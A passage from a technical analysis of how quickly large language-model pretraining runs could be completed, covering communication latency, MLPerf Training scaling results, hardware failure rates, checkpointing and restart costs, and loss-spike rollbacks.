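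A delay of 9 microseconds is optimistic for a large cluster. Combining results among the eight GPUs of one server already takes about 10 microseconds, and Meta reports network delays of up to tens of microseconds in the cluster that trained Llama 3. According to Epoch AI, the delay grows with the logarithm of the number of servers under a common method of combining results.

| Delay per exchange | Minimum step, 126 layers | 240,000 steps | 1 million steps |
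|---|---|---|---|
| 9 microseconds | 4.5 milliseconds | 18 minutes | 1.3 hours |
| 30 microseconds | 15 milliseconds | 1 hour | 4.2 hours |
| 100 microseconds | 50 milliseconds | 3.4 hours | 14 hours |

These are minimums, because they allow time for only the smallest possible arithmetic operation. A schedule that also keeps the chips busy takes three times as long, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas.

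Current runs are far above this floor. A typical matrix multiplication in the training of Falcon-180B took about a millisecond, more than 200 times the minimum measured on the A100, and Llama 3's 6.2-second step was more than a thousand times longer than 4.5 milliseconds. A rival with ample hardware would have problems with bandwidth and with dividing the work among chips long before latency became a problem.

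### Larger groups of chips on fast links

Faster connections let more chips work on the same layer. Suppose 64 GPUs could share each layer of Llama 3 405B over links as fast as those inside a server. The arithmetic per token would fall from 6 microseconds with eight GPUs to 0.75, and exchanging data between the GPUs would take about 0.6. A sequence would pass through the model nearly five times as fast as with eight GPUs if the GPUs alternated between arithmetic and exchange, and eight times as fast if the exchange fully overlapped with the arithmetic.

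Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated better hardware. The last column shows the shortest efficient duration for the same compute, calculated from their results using the square-root relation.

| Hardware | Largest efficient three-month run, dense model (FLOP) | Duration for the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers on an ordinary network | 2 × 10^28 | 100% |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 | 45% |
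| All GPUs on links as fast as those inside a server | 4 × 10^29 | 22% |
| Fast links and shorter delays | 5 × 10^31 | 2% |

Shortening delays and improving the links between servers achieve far more together than either does alone. Delays have improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware, according to Epoch AI, so better links are the more realistic gain. They also help indirectly by letting a developer spread the weights across enough chips that each chip's share fits into the small, fast memory on the chip itself. The chip then no longer has to read the same weights from its main memory for every portion of the batch.

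### Computing and sending at the same time

Some exchanges are harder than others to carry out while the chips are calculating. In tensor parallelism, the chips can't send a result until they have calculated it, and the next operation needs the combined result. Developers get around this by splitting each multiplication into pieces and sending the results of the first pieces while the chips calculate the rest. Smaller pieces run somewhat less efficiently, but the time saved can be much greater than the time lost. In a test on one server, Si and colleagues made a tensor-parallel calculation 1.57 times as fast.

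Fetching weights is easier to overlap with computation, because the weights each chip will need are known in advance. Fan and colleagues schedule the fetches separately for each matrix instead of for a whole layer, so that a multiplication doesn't wait for weights it doesn't use. On 256 to 1,024 GPUs, this made training 1.05 to 1.55 times as fast as with another Nvidia system that also divides the weights among chips.

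As the cluster grows, less of this traffic can overlap with the arithmetic. The time available to hide a weight transfer depends on how many tokens use those weights, and doubling the number of chips with a fixed batch halves the tokens per chip. In mixture-of-experts models, each expert processes only some of the tokens. If eight chips share 192 experts and each token uses eight experts, as in the K2 Team's flagship, each expert receives only a third as many tokens as each chip contributes.

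Sending data can also slow down the arithmetic, because GPUs normally use some of their processing units to send it. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) presents software that addresses this and other problems and raised training throughput by up to 5.28%. Meta's MTIA 300 chip has separate engines for communication. Bland, Antunes and colleagues report in *HCCL* (2026) that these engines move up to 940 gigabytes per second within a rack and slow simultaneous computation by less than 0.5%.

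Overlapping computation with communication can at most halve the time a step takes. If each takes one second, doing both at once takes one second instead of two. If one takes much longer than the other, overlapping them saves little time.

### Wider and shallower models

Fewer layers lower a model's latency floor, and wider layers give each chip larger matrices to work on. *K2-Horizon* reports that the K2 Team's flagship has 61 layers, so its latency floor is about half that of Llama 3 405B if each layer needs the same number of exchanges.

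In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, halving the number of layers has the same effect on the limits as doubling the batch size. They found little research on how much performance a model loses when it is made wider and shallower, so they inferred current practice from the models in the Chinchilla study, where the number of layers grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.27.

A developer that designs a model for speed could choose its depth, but a rival that follows an existing recipe has to keep that recipe's depth. Changing the depth creates a new model, and the rival can no longer tell from the original run which settings will work.

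### Synchronizing less often

All these limits assume that every copy of the model exchanges gradients at every step. Low-communication training drops this requirement. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, several groups of chips each train their own copy for many steps, often hundreds, without communicating. They then average their changes, and a second optimizer applies the result to all the copies.

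This removes most data-parallel traffic and allows the groups to be in distant data centres, so a rival whose chips are in several places could use them for one run. It would do much less to shorten individual steps, because each group must still exchange tensor-parallel and pipeline data and run its layers in order. In Llama 3's run, gradient traffic took at most 0.4 seconds of each 6.2-second step at full network speed, so removing it would have saved at most 6%. The saving becomes large only when steps already take less than about a second or when the connections between groups are slow.

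The number of steps also stays the same if the groups together process as many tokens per step as before. Because the copies diverge between exchanges, the updates differ from those of the original run, so a rival that used this method would have to test whether the model still reached the same loss.

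## What timed benchmarks show about adding chips

MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. Companies submit times for clusters of many sizes, which makes it the best public test of strong scaling. Its Llama 3.1 405B task, part of the suite from June 2025 to June 2026, uses the same model as the Meta run described above. The fastest time is 7.07 minutes on 8,192 chips, but the task trains on about one six-thousandth as many tokens as Meta's run.

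### The rules of the Llama 3.1 405B task

MLCommons first tried starting the task from an early checkpoint, made after 32 billion tokens, but the results varied too much between runs, according to its *About MLPerf Training*. The task therefore starts from Meta's finished model and continues training it on C4 web text in sequences of 8,192 tokens.

The finished model would have learned little from C4, so MLCommons also replaced the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into numbered tokens. The new tokenizer has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens instead of 128,000, and the model has to relearn which piece of text each number stands for.

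Training stops when the model's log perplexity, its average loss per token, falls to 5.6 on 5,760 sequences outside the training data. At that level, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.4%. The older GPT-3 task in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* had a target of 2.69, which corresponds to a probability of about 7%. The Llama model is therefore still far from its original quality when the benchmark run ends.

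Submitters choose their chips, software and batch size, and how to divide the work. In the Closed division, which is for comparing systems, they must train the reference model. The rules fix most other settings, set the learning rate by a formula based on the batch size, and forbid searching for better values. Each submitter runs the task three times, and MLCommons reports the median.

A submitter also can't win by finding a way to learn from less text. MLCommons publishes how many sequences the reference version needs at several batch sizes, and adjusts the times of runs that need fewer. *Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs*, by the GitHub user psyhtest, describes a run of a smaller task that reached its target after 180,576 sequences. The run failed the check, which required at least 206,333, and one proposed remedy was to slow the learning down.

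The measured time excludes start-up. NVIDIA's guide to reproducing its 2025 results shows that timing begins after the software has loaded and warmed up the model, and ends when an evaluation meets the target. In the guide's example, from a smaller fine-tuning task, start-up took 149 seconds and the timed part took 91.

### Times and scaling efficiency

The table below lists results for Llama 3.1 405B and for DeepSeek-V3, which MLCommons added in June 2026. The GB200 and the faster GB300 are NVIDIA Blackwell chips. The 2025 times are MLCommons results reported in two NVIDIA posts, one on the June round and one on the November round. Most of the 2026 times come from MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), a collection of statements by submitters, including the server maker HPE and the cloud company CoreWeave. The time for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service,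 comes from NVIDIA's list of the fastest results.

| Task | Round | Submitter | Chips | Batch (sequences) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | June 2025 | NVIDIA | 512 GB200 | 896 | 121.09 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | November 2025 | NVIDIA | 5,120 Blackwell | not stated | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | June 2026 | HPE | one rack of 72 GB300 | not stated | 475 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | June 2026 | CoreWeave | 4,096 GB300 | not stated | 9.77 |
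| Llama 3.1 405B | June 2026 | Azure | 8,192 GB200 | about 1,000 (estimate) | 7.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | June 2026 | CoreWeave | 2,048 GB300 | not stated | 5.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | June 2026 | CoreWeave | 4,096 GB300 | not stated | 3.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | June 2026 | CoreWeave | 8,192 GB300 | not stated | 2.02 |

The estimate of Azure's batch size uses its time per step, which Feedbagel's *Azure achieves record MLPerf training time for Llama 405B using 8,192-GPU cluster* gives as about 1.27 seconds. At most 334 steps fit into 7.07 minutes. MLCommons' reference data, covered below, imply that a run with so few steps needs batches of at least 900 sequences, and somewhat more because evaluation leaves time for fewer steps.

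Scaling efficiency is the speed-up divided by the increase in the number of chips.

| Comparison | Increase in chips | Speed-up | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 2,048 to 4,096 GB300 | 2× | 1.79× | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 4,096 to 8,192 GB300 | 2× | 1.53× | 76% |
| Llama 405B, 72 to 4,096 GB300 (HPE, CoreWeave) | 57× | 49× | 85% |
| Llama 405B, 5,120 to 8,192 Blackwell (NVIDIA, Azure) | 1.6× | 1.41× | 88% |
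| Llama 405B, 512 to 8,192 GB200 (NVIDIA, Azure) | 16× | 17.1× | 107% |

The DeepSeek-V3 rows are the best evidence because only they keep the submitter, chip and round the same. The run on 8,192 chips used 46% more chip time than the run on 2,048 to reach the same target, so CoreWeave's description of this scaling as "near-linear" is generous. MLCommons puts the uncertainty of such benchmark times at very roughly 5%, too little to explain all of the extra chip time.

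An efficiency of 107% can't come from adding chips. The two runs were a year apart, and NVIDIA's software improved in the meantime. NVIDIA says that software changes alone made GB300 chips 1.3 times as fast on DeepSeek-V3 in three months. The 88% figure also compares runs from two rounds, and newer software probably raised it too.

The comparison between HPE and CoreWeave covers the widest range of cluster sizes within one round, but the two companies may have tuned their systems differently. HPE may also have left some chips in its rack idle. *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026) reports that Azure's cluster spanned 128 racks, which works out to 64 chips per rack. If HPE also used 64, the efficiency falls to 76%.

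### More tokens or slower chips

A larger cluster can lose efficiency because it needs more tokens to reach the target, because each chip works more slowly, or both:

> efficiency = (tokens needed before ÷ tokens needed after) × (speed per chip after ÷ speed per chip before)

The first factor depends on the batch size. MLCommons' *Contributing* gives reference data on this for Llama 3.1 405B. The last column gives the highest efficiency possible if the batch size and the number of chips both double and no chip slows down.

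| Batch (sequences) | Batch (million tokens) | Sequences needed | Steps | Highest efficiency for the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,152 | 9.4 | 313,344 | 272 | |
| 2,304 | 18.9 | 368,640 | 160 | 85% |
| 4,608 | 37.7 | 488,448 | 106 | 75% |

These numbers fit the curve for trading tokens against steps to within 1%, with minimums of about 50 steps and 256,000 sequences. Even with perfect hardware scaling, the first doubling of the batch would therefore speed up training by only a factor of 1.7, and the second by another factor of 1.5.

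If Azure's batch was about 1,000 sequences, it was slightly larger than the 896 in NVIDIA's settings for 512 chips, and the run needed about 2% more tokens. In that case, the speed-up between the two runs came almost entirely from the chips and their software. Each chip's share of a step fell from about 14,300 tokens to about 1,000, yet its average speed rose by 9%. If better software had made each chip 1.3 times as fast over that year, the larger cluster would have kept about 84% of the smaller one's speed per chip. The software gain for this model could be larger, in which case that figure would be lower.

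CoreWeave's statement doesn't include the batch sizes for DeepSeek-V3, so the same calculation isn't possible for that model. If CoreWeave kept the batch size the same, the chips slowed by 10% in the first doubling and 24% in the second. If it doubled the batch size each time and DeepSeek-V3 responds to larger batches as Llama does, the extra tokens could explain nearly all of the loss.

Network vendors' claims are ambiguous in the same way. Cisco reports 76% to 80% efficiency when it doubled the number of chips for language-model pretraining, and credits its network equipment. One of its tasks was Llama 3.1 8B, and the reference version of that task needs 53% more sequences when the batch grows from 64 to 128. That increase alone would limit efficiency to 66%, so readers can infer little about a network from an 80% figure without knowing the batch sizes.

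Azure's step times better isolate the delay added by the network. With the same amount of work per chip, steps took almost exactly as long on 8,192 chips as on 7,168, so connecting more chips added almost no time over that small range. However, this is weak scaling, not strong scaling.

### How the task differs from a full run

With a batch of 1,152 sequences, the Llama task uses 2.6 billion tokens, or 0.016% of the 15.6 trillion in Meta's run. At the speed of the 7.07-minute run, 8,192 GB200 chips would need about a month to process all 15.6 trillion. For a model of this size, NVIDIA's own figures therefore don't support its claim that clusters like these can shorten training cycles from several months to minutes or hours.

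Starting from a finished model also changes how batch size affects learning. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical batch size of about 0.5 million tokens for a run of 2.6 billion tokens. The benchmark uses batches of 9.4 million tokens and still needs only 22% more than the minimum number of tokens. Meta's earlier training is probably much of the reason such large batches work, since the usable batch size rises early in a run. The reference data are therefore a poor guide to the batch size for a run that starts from random weights.

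MLCommons sets its targets where the loss is still falling fairly quickly, because once the curve flattens, small random differences in loss change the finishing time too much for a good benchmark. A full pretraining run spends most of its time on the flat part, where making up for a slightly worse loss can take many extra tokens.

Settings that matter little over a million training steps can largely determine the result of a test that lasts only a few hundred. In the Open division, which allows more changes, HPE cut its single-rack time from 475 minutes to 158 by shortening the warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises to its full value. Using smaller batches as well cut the time to 50 minutes. Neither change made the chips faster, and a full run would gain very little from a shorter warm-up.

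The short benchmark runs also understate the time lost to interruptions. Azure's run used about 970 chip-hours, while Meta's used 30.84 million GPU-hours, so Meta's hardware had about 32,000 times as much time to fail. The benchmark's timing also excludes startup, which a real run has to repeat after a failure.

Vendors tune their submissions for each cluster size, and NVIDIA warns that its settings may perform worse on other sizes, but a developer planning a run of several weeks also has good reason to spend time on tuning. The number format is a more serious concern. NVIDIA credits its 2026 results partly to a 4-bit format, and a benchmark run of a few hundred steps is too short to show whether small rounding errors would harm a model over trillions of tokens.

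### What carries over to a run of several months

Time per step is the benchmark result that applies best to a full run, because the arithmetic and data traffic in a step hardly depend on how much training came before. In Meta's run, each H100 processed 1,024 tokens per step, which took 6.2 seconds. Azure's GB200 chips took about 1.27 seconds for a similar number of tokens each. At Meta's batch size, 16,384 of these chips would each do the same amount of work per step, and 930,000 steps of 1.27 seconds would take 13.7 days without interruptions. This estimate assumes that step time stays the same when the cluster doubles once more and that the number format works for the whole run.

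Frontier pretraining should also see falling returns from extra chips, though the exact percentages will probably differ. If a rival adds chips but keeps the original batch size, each chip works more slowly, but the run needs no extra tokens. Only experiments on ordinary pretraining can show how many extra tokens a larger batch would need.

Once a cluster is large, faster chips help more than additional ones. NVIDIA (2026) reports that in the November 2026 round, which no longer includes Llama 3.1 405B, 1,024 GB300 chips trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 8.03 minutes, and 1,024 of the newer Vera Rubin chips did so in 4.14 minutes. The newer chips were therefore 1.94 times as fast, while CoreWeave's increase from 4,096 to 8,192 chips gave a speed-up of 1.53 times. NVIDIA also says that Vera Rubin kept more than 97% efficiency when scaled from 256 to 1,024 chips, which suggests that most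 of the efficiency loss occurs at larger sizes.

The largest cluster in that round had 10,240 chips. The results therefore support using several thousand chips for one run, and probably somewhat more for a model with larger batches. The round didn't include the 100,000-chip clusters that a rival would need to finish in a few days.

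## Time lost to hardware failures and loss spikes

Unlike the benchmark runs, a full pretraining run is too long to avoid most failures. Meta's Llama 3 405B run stopped 466 times in 54 days, but its effective training time stayed above 90%.

It would be harder to keep that figure so high in a shorter run. Using ten times as many chips for the same work cuts the training time to a tenth but makes failures ten times as frequent, so the expected number of failures stays the same. Each failure normally stops the whole run for several minutes. Those minutes add up to days, and adding chips does not reduce that total.

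### How one failed chip stops a run

If one chip stops responding, the rest wait for its gradients. Standard communication software cannot continue without the missing chip, which may also have held the only current copy of its part of the weights and optimizer state. The job therefore stops, and every chip, including the thousands that were working normally, goes back to the last checkpoint.

*FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) breaks a conventional recovery into steps, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same sequence from production runs. The table combines their figures.

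| Stage | What happens | Time with conventional methods |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The job crashes with an error, or hangs until a timeout | About 1 minute for an error, 10 to 60 minutes for a hang |
| Diagnosis | Software or engineers find the faulty machine | 2 to 15 minutes if the error is clear, sometimes hours |
| Replacement | Another machine takes over and installs the software | Several minutes |
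| Reconnection | The chips set up their communication groups again | Up to 1,000 seconds on 2,048 GPUs |
| Reloading | Each chip loads its part of the checkpoint | Tens of seconds to minutes |
| Repeated work | The run redoes the steps since the checkpoint | Half the checkpoint interval on average |

Not every failure goes through all these stages. *MoFa* distinguishes three levels of recovery. After a software crash, only the affected processes need to be restarted. A hardware fault also requires replacing the faulty machine. If the cause is unknown, the scheduler reassigns machines to the whole job, which takes longest.

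Faults that produce no error message are the hardest to deal with. ByteDance's engineers once needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose a hang by hand. In another case, they needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find a GPU that was silently computing wrong results. Such errors spread quickly because one corrupted gradient enters the update that every copy of the model applies.

### How often chips fail

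Meta classed 419 of its 466 interruptions as unexpected, or one every 3.1 hours. It had planned the other 47, for maintenance or for changes to settings and data. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. (Meta's table gives the share for faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but 148 is 35% of 419.) Wan and colleagues quote 2.78 hours as the interval between Meta's hardware failures, but that figure is 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones.

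In 54 days, 16,384 GPUs accumulate 21.2 million GPU-hours, so the run had one unexpected interruption for about every 50,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses the same figure. At that rate, a single GPU would run for almost six years between failures, and a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. The figure includes software bugs; Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, or one for every 65,000 GPU-hours. If Meta used fewer GPUs for part of the 54 days, the true rate per GPU was higher.

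Failure rates differ a good deal between clusters. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) analysed 11 months of data from two Meta research clusters of the same basic design. The larger one had 6.50 failures per 1,000 days of running an eight-GPU machine, and the smaller one had 2.34. The paper suggests that heavier workloads may explain the difference. At the larger cluster's rate, it projects a failure every 1.8 hours on 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes on 131,072.

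Wan and colleagues list 155 incidents, excluding deliberate code changes, in a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the infrastructure company Lablup, counts 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. The last column of the table applies each rate to 26.4 million chip-hours, the total GPU time needed for Llama 3 405B's compute at Meta's steady speed per GPU.

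| Cluster | Chips | Chip-hours per failure | Failures in 26.4 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100 | 50,000 | 530 |
| Meta, larger research cluster | about 16,000 A100 | 30,000 | 890 |
| Meta, smaller research cluster | about 8,000 A100 | 82,000 | 320 |
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 Hopper | 130,000 | 200 |
| Lablup | 504 B200 | 39,000 | 670 |

These rates are only roughly comparable. Lablup's count is small and includes machines that had slowed down but not failed, and ByteDance's may leave out brief faults that cleared on their own. Rates also change over time. On Meta's larger research cluster, the 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 machine-days, partly because of a driver bug and a few machines with bad network links.

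A few bad machines often cause a large share of the problems. At Lablup, 3 of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a machine out of a training job. Kokolis and colleagues found 40 such machines by looking for repeated failures, and removing them cut the share of large jobs that failed from 14% to 4%. This search needs a history of failures, which a new cluster doesn't have. Epoch AI also notes that new hardware usually fails more often at first. A run of a few days on a new cluster could therefore have a higher failure rate than Meta's.

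Some faults slow a run without stopping it. A single slow machine delays every step because the others wait for it. *From Detection to Recovery* cites a study of large clusters in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow machines and finished 35% late on average. These delays lower utilization rather than effective training time, so a run can have few interruptions and still lose weeks.

### The best checkpoint interval

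Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but reduces the work that a failure destroys. Epoch AI derives the best compromise. Let t be the time between checkpoints, c the time that training pauses for each one, g the number of chips, and λ the number of failures per chip per hour. The share of time lost is then

> c/t + gλt/2

The first term is the pause of length c in every interval t. In the second term, gλ is the number of failures per hour in the whole cluster, and each failure destroys half an interval of work on average, because it is equally likely to come at any point between two checkpoints. Longer intervals shrink the first term and enlarge the second. The total is smallest where its derivative, −c/t² + gλ/2, is zero:

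> best interval = √(2c/gλ)

At this interval the two terms are equal, and their sum, the share of time lost, is √(2cgλ). Using four times as many chips halves the best interval and doubles the share of time lost.

For Llama 3 405B, Epoch AI estimates from the speed of Meta's storage that saving a checkpoint took about 2.5 seconds. With 16,384 GPUs and one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, the best interval between checkpoints is just under 4 minutes, and saving checkpoints and repeating lost work then take 2.1% of the time. Zhao and colleagues say that 30 minutes is a more typical interval. At Meta's failure rate, repeated work alone would then take 8% of the time. If effective training time was above 90%, that would leave less than 2% for all other lost time, so Meta probably saved more often.

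Saving checkpoints slowly loses much more time. On Meta's research clusters, a checkpoint typically stops training for about 5 minutes. Kokolis and colleagues calculate that this pause would need to fall to around 10 seconds for a job on 12,288 GPUs of the larger cluster to reach 90% effective training time.

Newer systems have nearly removed the pause for saving. The chips copy their state to ordinary memory while they keep computing, and send backups to other machines when the network is idle. ByteDance's ByteRobust can save after every step this way while slowing training by less than 0.9%. After a failure, only about a step of work is lost, and most of the remaining lost time goes to restarting the job.

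### The time that restarts take

Let r be the time from a failure until training resumes. The share of time lost becomes

> c/t + gλ(t/2 + r)

The best checkpoint interval stays the same, because r does not depend on t. With r at 10 minutes, restarts add 5.5 percentage points to Llama 3's lost time, for a total of 7.6%, which fits Meta's figure of more than 90% effective training time. If Meta lost less than a tenth of 54 days to 466 interruptions, each interruption took less than 17 minutes on average, including repeated work. Ten minutes is a reasonable round number for other clusters too. Wan and colleagues often saw recoveries of more than 10 minutes on about 10,000 GPUs, and Lablup's automatic system made a new attempt about every 11 minutes.

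The problem for a short run is that restarts do not speed up when the developer adds chips. Training Llama 3 405B takes 26.4 million chip-hours whether 16,384 chips work for 67 days or 163,840 chips work for 6.7 days. At one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, either run should expect about 530 failures, and each failure stops every chip:

> restart floor = chip-hours × λ × r

With ten-minute restarts, this comes to 88 hours, or about 3.7 days. The other failure rates in the table above give minimums of 1.4 to 6.2 days.

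Even this is optimistic for very large clusters, because it assumes that nothing fails during a restart. Suppose instead that chips fail at the same rate while the job is restarting, and that each new failure forces the restart to begin again. The expected duration, leaving out checkpoint losses, is then

> duration = uninterrupted training time × e^(gλr)

The table applies this to the compute of Llama 3 405B, as if any number of chips could share the work perfectly.

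| Chips | Time between failures | Training time without failures (days) | With 10-minute restarts (days) | With 1-minute restarts (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 67.1 | 70.9 | 67.5 |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 11.0 | 15.3 | 11.4 |
| 300,000 | 10 minutes | 3.7 | 10.0 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 1.1 | 31 | 1.5 |

The run is shortest when the time between failures equals the restart time, and it then lasts about 2.7 times the floor. With ten-minute restarts, this happens at 300,000 chips, and adding more makes the run longer. Real clusters should do somewhat better than the table suggests, because a second failure during a restart may only add one more machine to replace, and waiting chips may fail less often than busy ones. The shortest possible run with ten-minute restarts would then lie between the floor of 3.7 days and the table's 10 days.

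Faster chips reduce the minimum time lost to failures because the same run needs fewer chip-hours. The training steps of Llama 3 405B would take 5.4 million chip-hours at the benchmark speed of Azure's GB200 chips. The run would have 110 to 140 failures, depending on whether Meta's or Lablup's failure rate applies, and would lose 18 to 23 hours to ten-minute restarts. The minimum grows in proportion to a run's compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP at Llama 3's speed per chip would have about 1,400 failures and lose almost ten days to restarts.

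### Interruptions that do not depend on chip-hours

The amount of planned maintenance depends on how long a run lasts. Meta's firmware and operating system updates interrupted the Llama 3 run at least once a day, but a week-long run could postpone most of them. The risk of a power cut or storm also depends on the run's length, as well as the number of sites, so a short run is less likely to be affected by one.

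Engineers also choose to restart runs to improve the code. ByteDance restarted one job on 1,000 GPUs, for faults and for improvements, so often that it took 28 separate runs in ten days. Restarting for improvements can be worth the time. Successive improvements raised utilization to 1.25 times its initial level in ByteDance's three-month run, and to 1.58 times in a one-month run of a mixture-of-experts model. A developer that starts with finished code needs few of these restarts and trains at the higher speed from the first day.

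Other faults appear only when a cluster reaches a certain size. In the training run that Lablup describes, tests on 2 to 4 machines did not reveal a storage bottleneck that appeared on 60. During the same project, one start-up took more than eight hours because processes reading the training data conflicted with each other. A very large cluster may have more problems of this kind, and a run of a few days leaves little time to fix them.

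Restart time can also grow with the number of chips. When Wan and colleagues stopped a whole job and put it back in the queue, it took 454 seconds to resume on 2,048 GPUs and 768 seconds on 16,384. If each further doubling of the GPU count added as much time as the last one did, resuming on 131,072 GPUs would take more than 19 minutes.

### Do failures limit scaling?

Epoch AI argues that hardware failures will not limit the size of training runs. It calculates the number of GPUs at which failures would come as fast as the cluster can save checkpoints. If a save takes 2.5 seconds, this happens at about 70 million GPUs. If each GPU instead sends its 4 gigabytes of state to the memory of four others, a save takes 0.32 seconds and the limit rises to 560 million. If the model grows along with the cluster, the limit is at least 94 billion GPUs.

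The calculation leaves out restart time, which would change the result a great deal. Epoch AI lists recovery as one of the three ways failures lose time, and roughly estimates it at 5 minutes for Llama 3. A cluster of 70 million GPUs would have a failure every 2.6 seconds, so a job that needed ten seconds to restart would hardly ever run. With five-minute restarts, a cluster of 600,000 GPUs, less than a hundredth of Epoch AI's lower limit, would already fail about as often as it could recover.

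Epoch AI's conclusion can still be right if recovery becomes nearly instant. It proposes keeping spare machines running and having them read the lost state directly from other GPUs' memory, which it says only Google has demonstrated. In a cluster of a million GPUs with 20 machine failures an hour, 480 spares, less than 0.4% of the cluster's machines, would be enough even if each replacement took a day. So the useful number of chips depends on how fast the developer can restart the job, and failures don't set a fixed limit on it.

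### Faster recovery

Wan and colleagues describe ByteRobust, a system that shortens almost every stage of recovery. It checks for faults in the operating system every 2 seconds, in the GPUs every 10 and in the network every 30, so it often avoids the ten-minute wait for a timeout. When a job hangs, it compares what the processes on all the machines were doing and looks for the ones that differ from the majority. It then removes the whole group of machines they belong to, typically eight in a 9,600-GPU job, even though only one or two are likely to be faulty. Losing a few good machines wastes less computing time than keeping thousands of GPUs idle during a longer search.

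The system keeps spare machines ready with their software already loaded. Four spares are enough for a job on 1,024 machines in 99% of cases, according to ByteDance's failure statistics. The system stores each GPU's backup on a machine outside that GPU's groups, so removing a suspect group never removes both copies. For code changes, it keeps the machines in place and restarts only the training processes, which takes 65 seconds instead of 768 seconds on 16,384 GPUs.

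To find GPUs that compute wrong results without reporting an error, ByteRobust divides the machines into groups twice, like the rows and columns of a grid, and repeats a reduced version of the training job in each group. The faulty machine is where the failing row and column cross. ByteRobust needed this procedure for only 1.23% of the failures in 19 large jobs. Removing a machine based on routine checks resolved 33%, and retrying resolved 23%.

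With this system, the three-month run on 9,600 GPUs reached 97% effective training time. If that was the average for the whole run, the run lost about 65 hours to the 175 incidents the researchers list, or about 22 minutes each. But once the system had located a common fault, it usually restarted training in a minute or two. Rare faults probably account for much of the difference. For example, when the loss stopped being a valid number, recovery took 71 minutes on average.

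The size of the cluster also contributes to the high percentage of time lost. A Llama-3-sized run with the same losses per chip-hour would lose 3.4 days, however many chips it used. That is 5% of the total time if the training itself takes 67 days, but a third if it takes a week.

Zhao and colleagues cut recovery further in a small test, from about 1,000 seconds to 29 on 128 GPUs. Their system saves state at every step, loads the software onto spare machines in advance, and sets up only the connections that training needs. It also reloads the model while the machines reconnect. At 29 seconds each, recovering from 530 failures would take just over four hours. But 128 GPUs is less than a hundredth of Llama 3's cluster, and reconnecting is one of the stages that take longer as clusters grow.

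Recovery can be much slower in ordinary practice, as it was at Lablup. Its system tried to restart failed jobs automatically in 12 cases, making 73 attempts in all, and got training running again in only four of the 12. The median downtime was 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours when people handled the recovery. A floor based on ten minutes per failure therefore assumes a good operator who usually succeeds on the first attempt.

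### Continuing with fewer chips

A run could avoid the restart floor if the healthy chips kept working. Llama 3 trained on 16,384 GPUs that held 128 copies of the model. If each failure stopped only the affected copy for ten minutes, the cluster would lose 1/128 of its work during that time. All 530 failures together would then delay the run by about 41 minutes instead of nearly four days. With more copies, each failure would delay the run even less, so the total delay would shrink as the developer added chips.

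The missing copy's share of the batch, 16 sequences per step, could be dropped or redistributed. Dropping it makes the batch 0.8% smaller, a slight departure from the recipe. If the other copies take it over, some must process 17 sequences instead of 16 while the rest wait, which lengthens the step by up to 6%. At ten minutes per failure, that would add about five and a half hours to the run.

Zhao and colleagues list several systems that can train through partial failures. In Bamboo, machines duplicate some of each other's computation so that if one fails, another can take over quickly. Oobleck and Recycle continue training with pipelines of different shapes, and nonuniform tensor parallelism lets groups of different sizes work together. These methods often add overhead to normal training, such as Bamboo's duplicate work or extra idle time in the pipeline. Wan and colleagues object that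 such systems support only certain forms of parallelism, whereas frontier runs combine several.

When each chip stores only a slice of the weights and optimizer state, as in the K2 Team's flagship run, a run that loses a chip needs a backup of that chip's slice in another machine's memory before it can continue. A replacement machine also has to load that state before it can join, so fast recovery is useful even in a run that never stops completely.

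### Loss spikes and rollbacks

A run can also lose progress when all its hardware is working. In a loss spike, the training loss jumps, sometimes to many times its normal level. It often returns to normal within a few steps, but sometimes it stays high, and the developer has to restart from a checkpoint saved before the spike. The number of spikes depends on the number of training steps and the training recipe, so adding chips does not change it unless the batch size also changes.

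*K2-Horizon* documents discarded training in unusual detail. The K2 Team counts a loss as a spike when it exceeds the recent median by more than five times the usual fluctuation. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and normally resumed from the latest one after a spike. It counts a return to an older checkpoint, which discards more than 250 steps, as a rollback.

| Model | Steps | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) | Share of spikes on discarded branches |
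|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 3 | 6,005 | 3% |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 1 | 453 | 0.4% |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 43 | 22,124 | 21% |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 13 | 2,747 | 5% |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 5 | 2,072 | 9% |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 29 | 4,217 | 69% |
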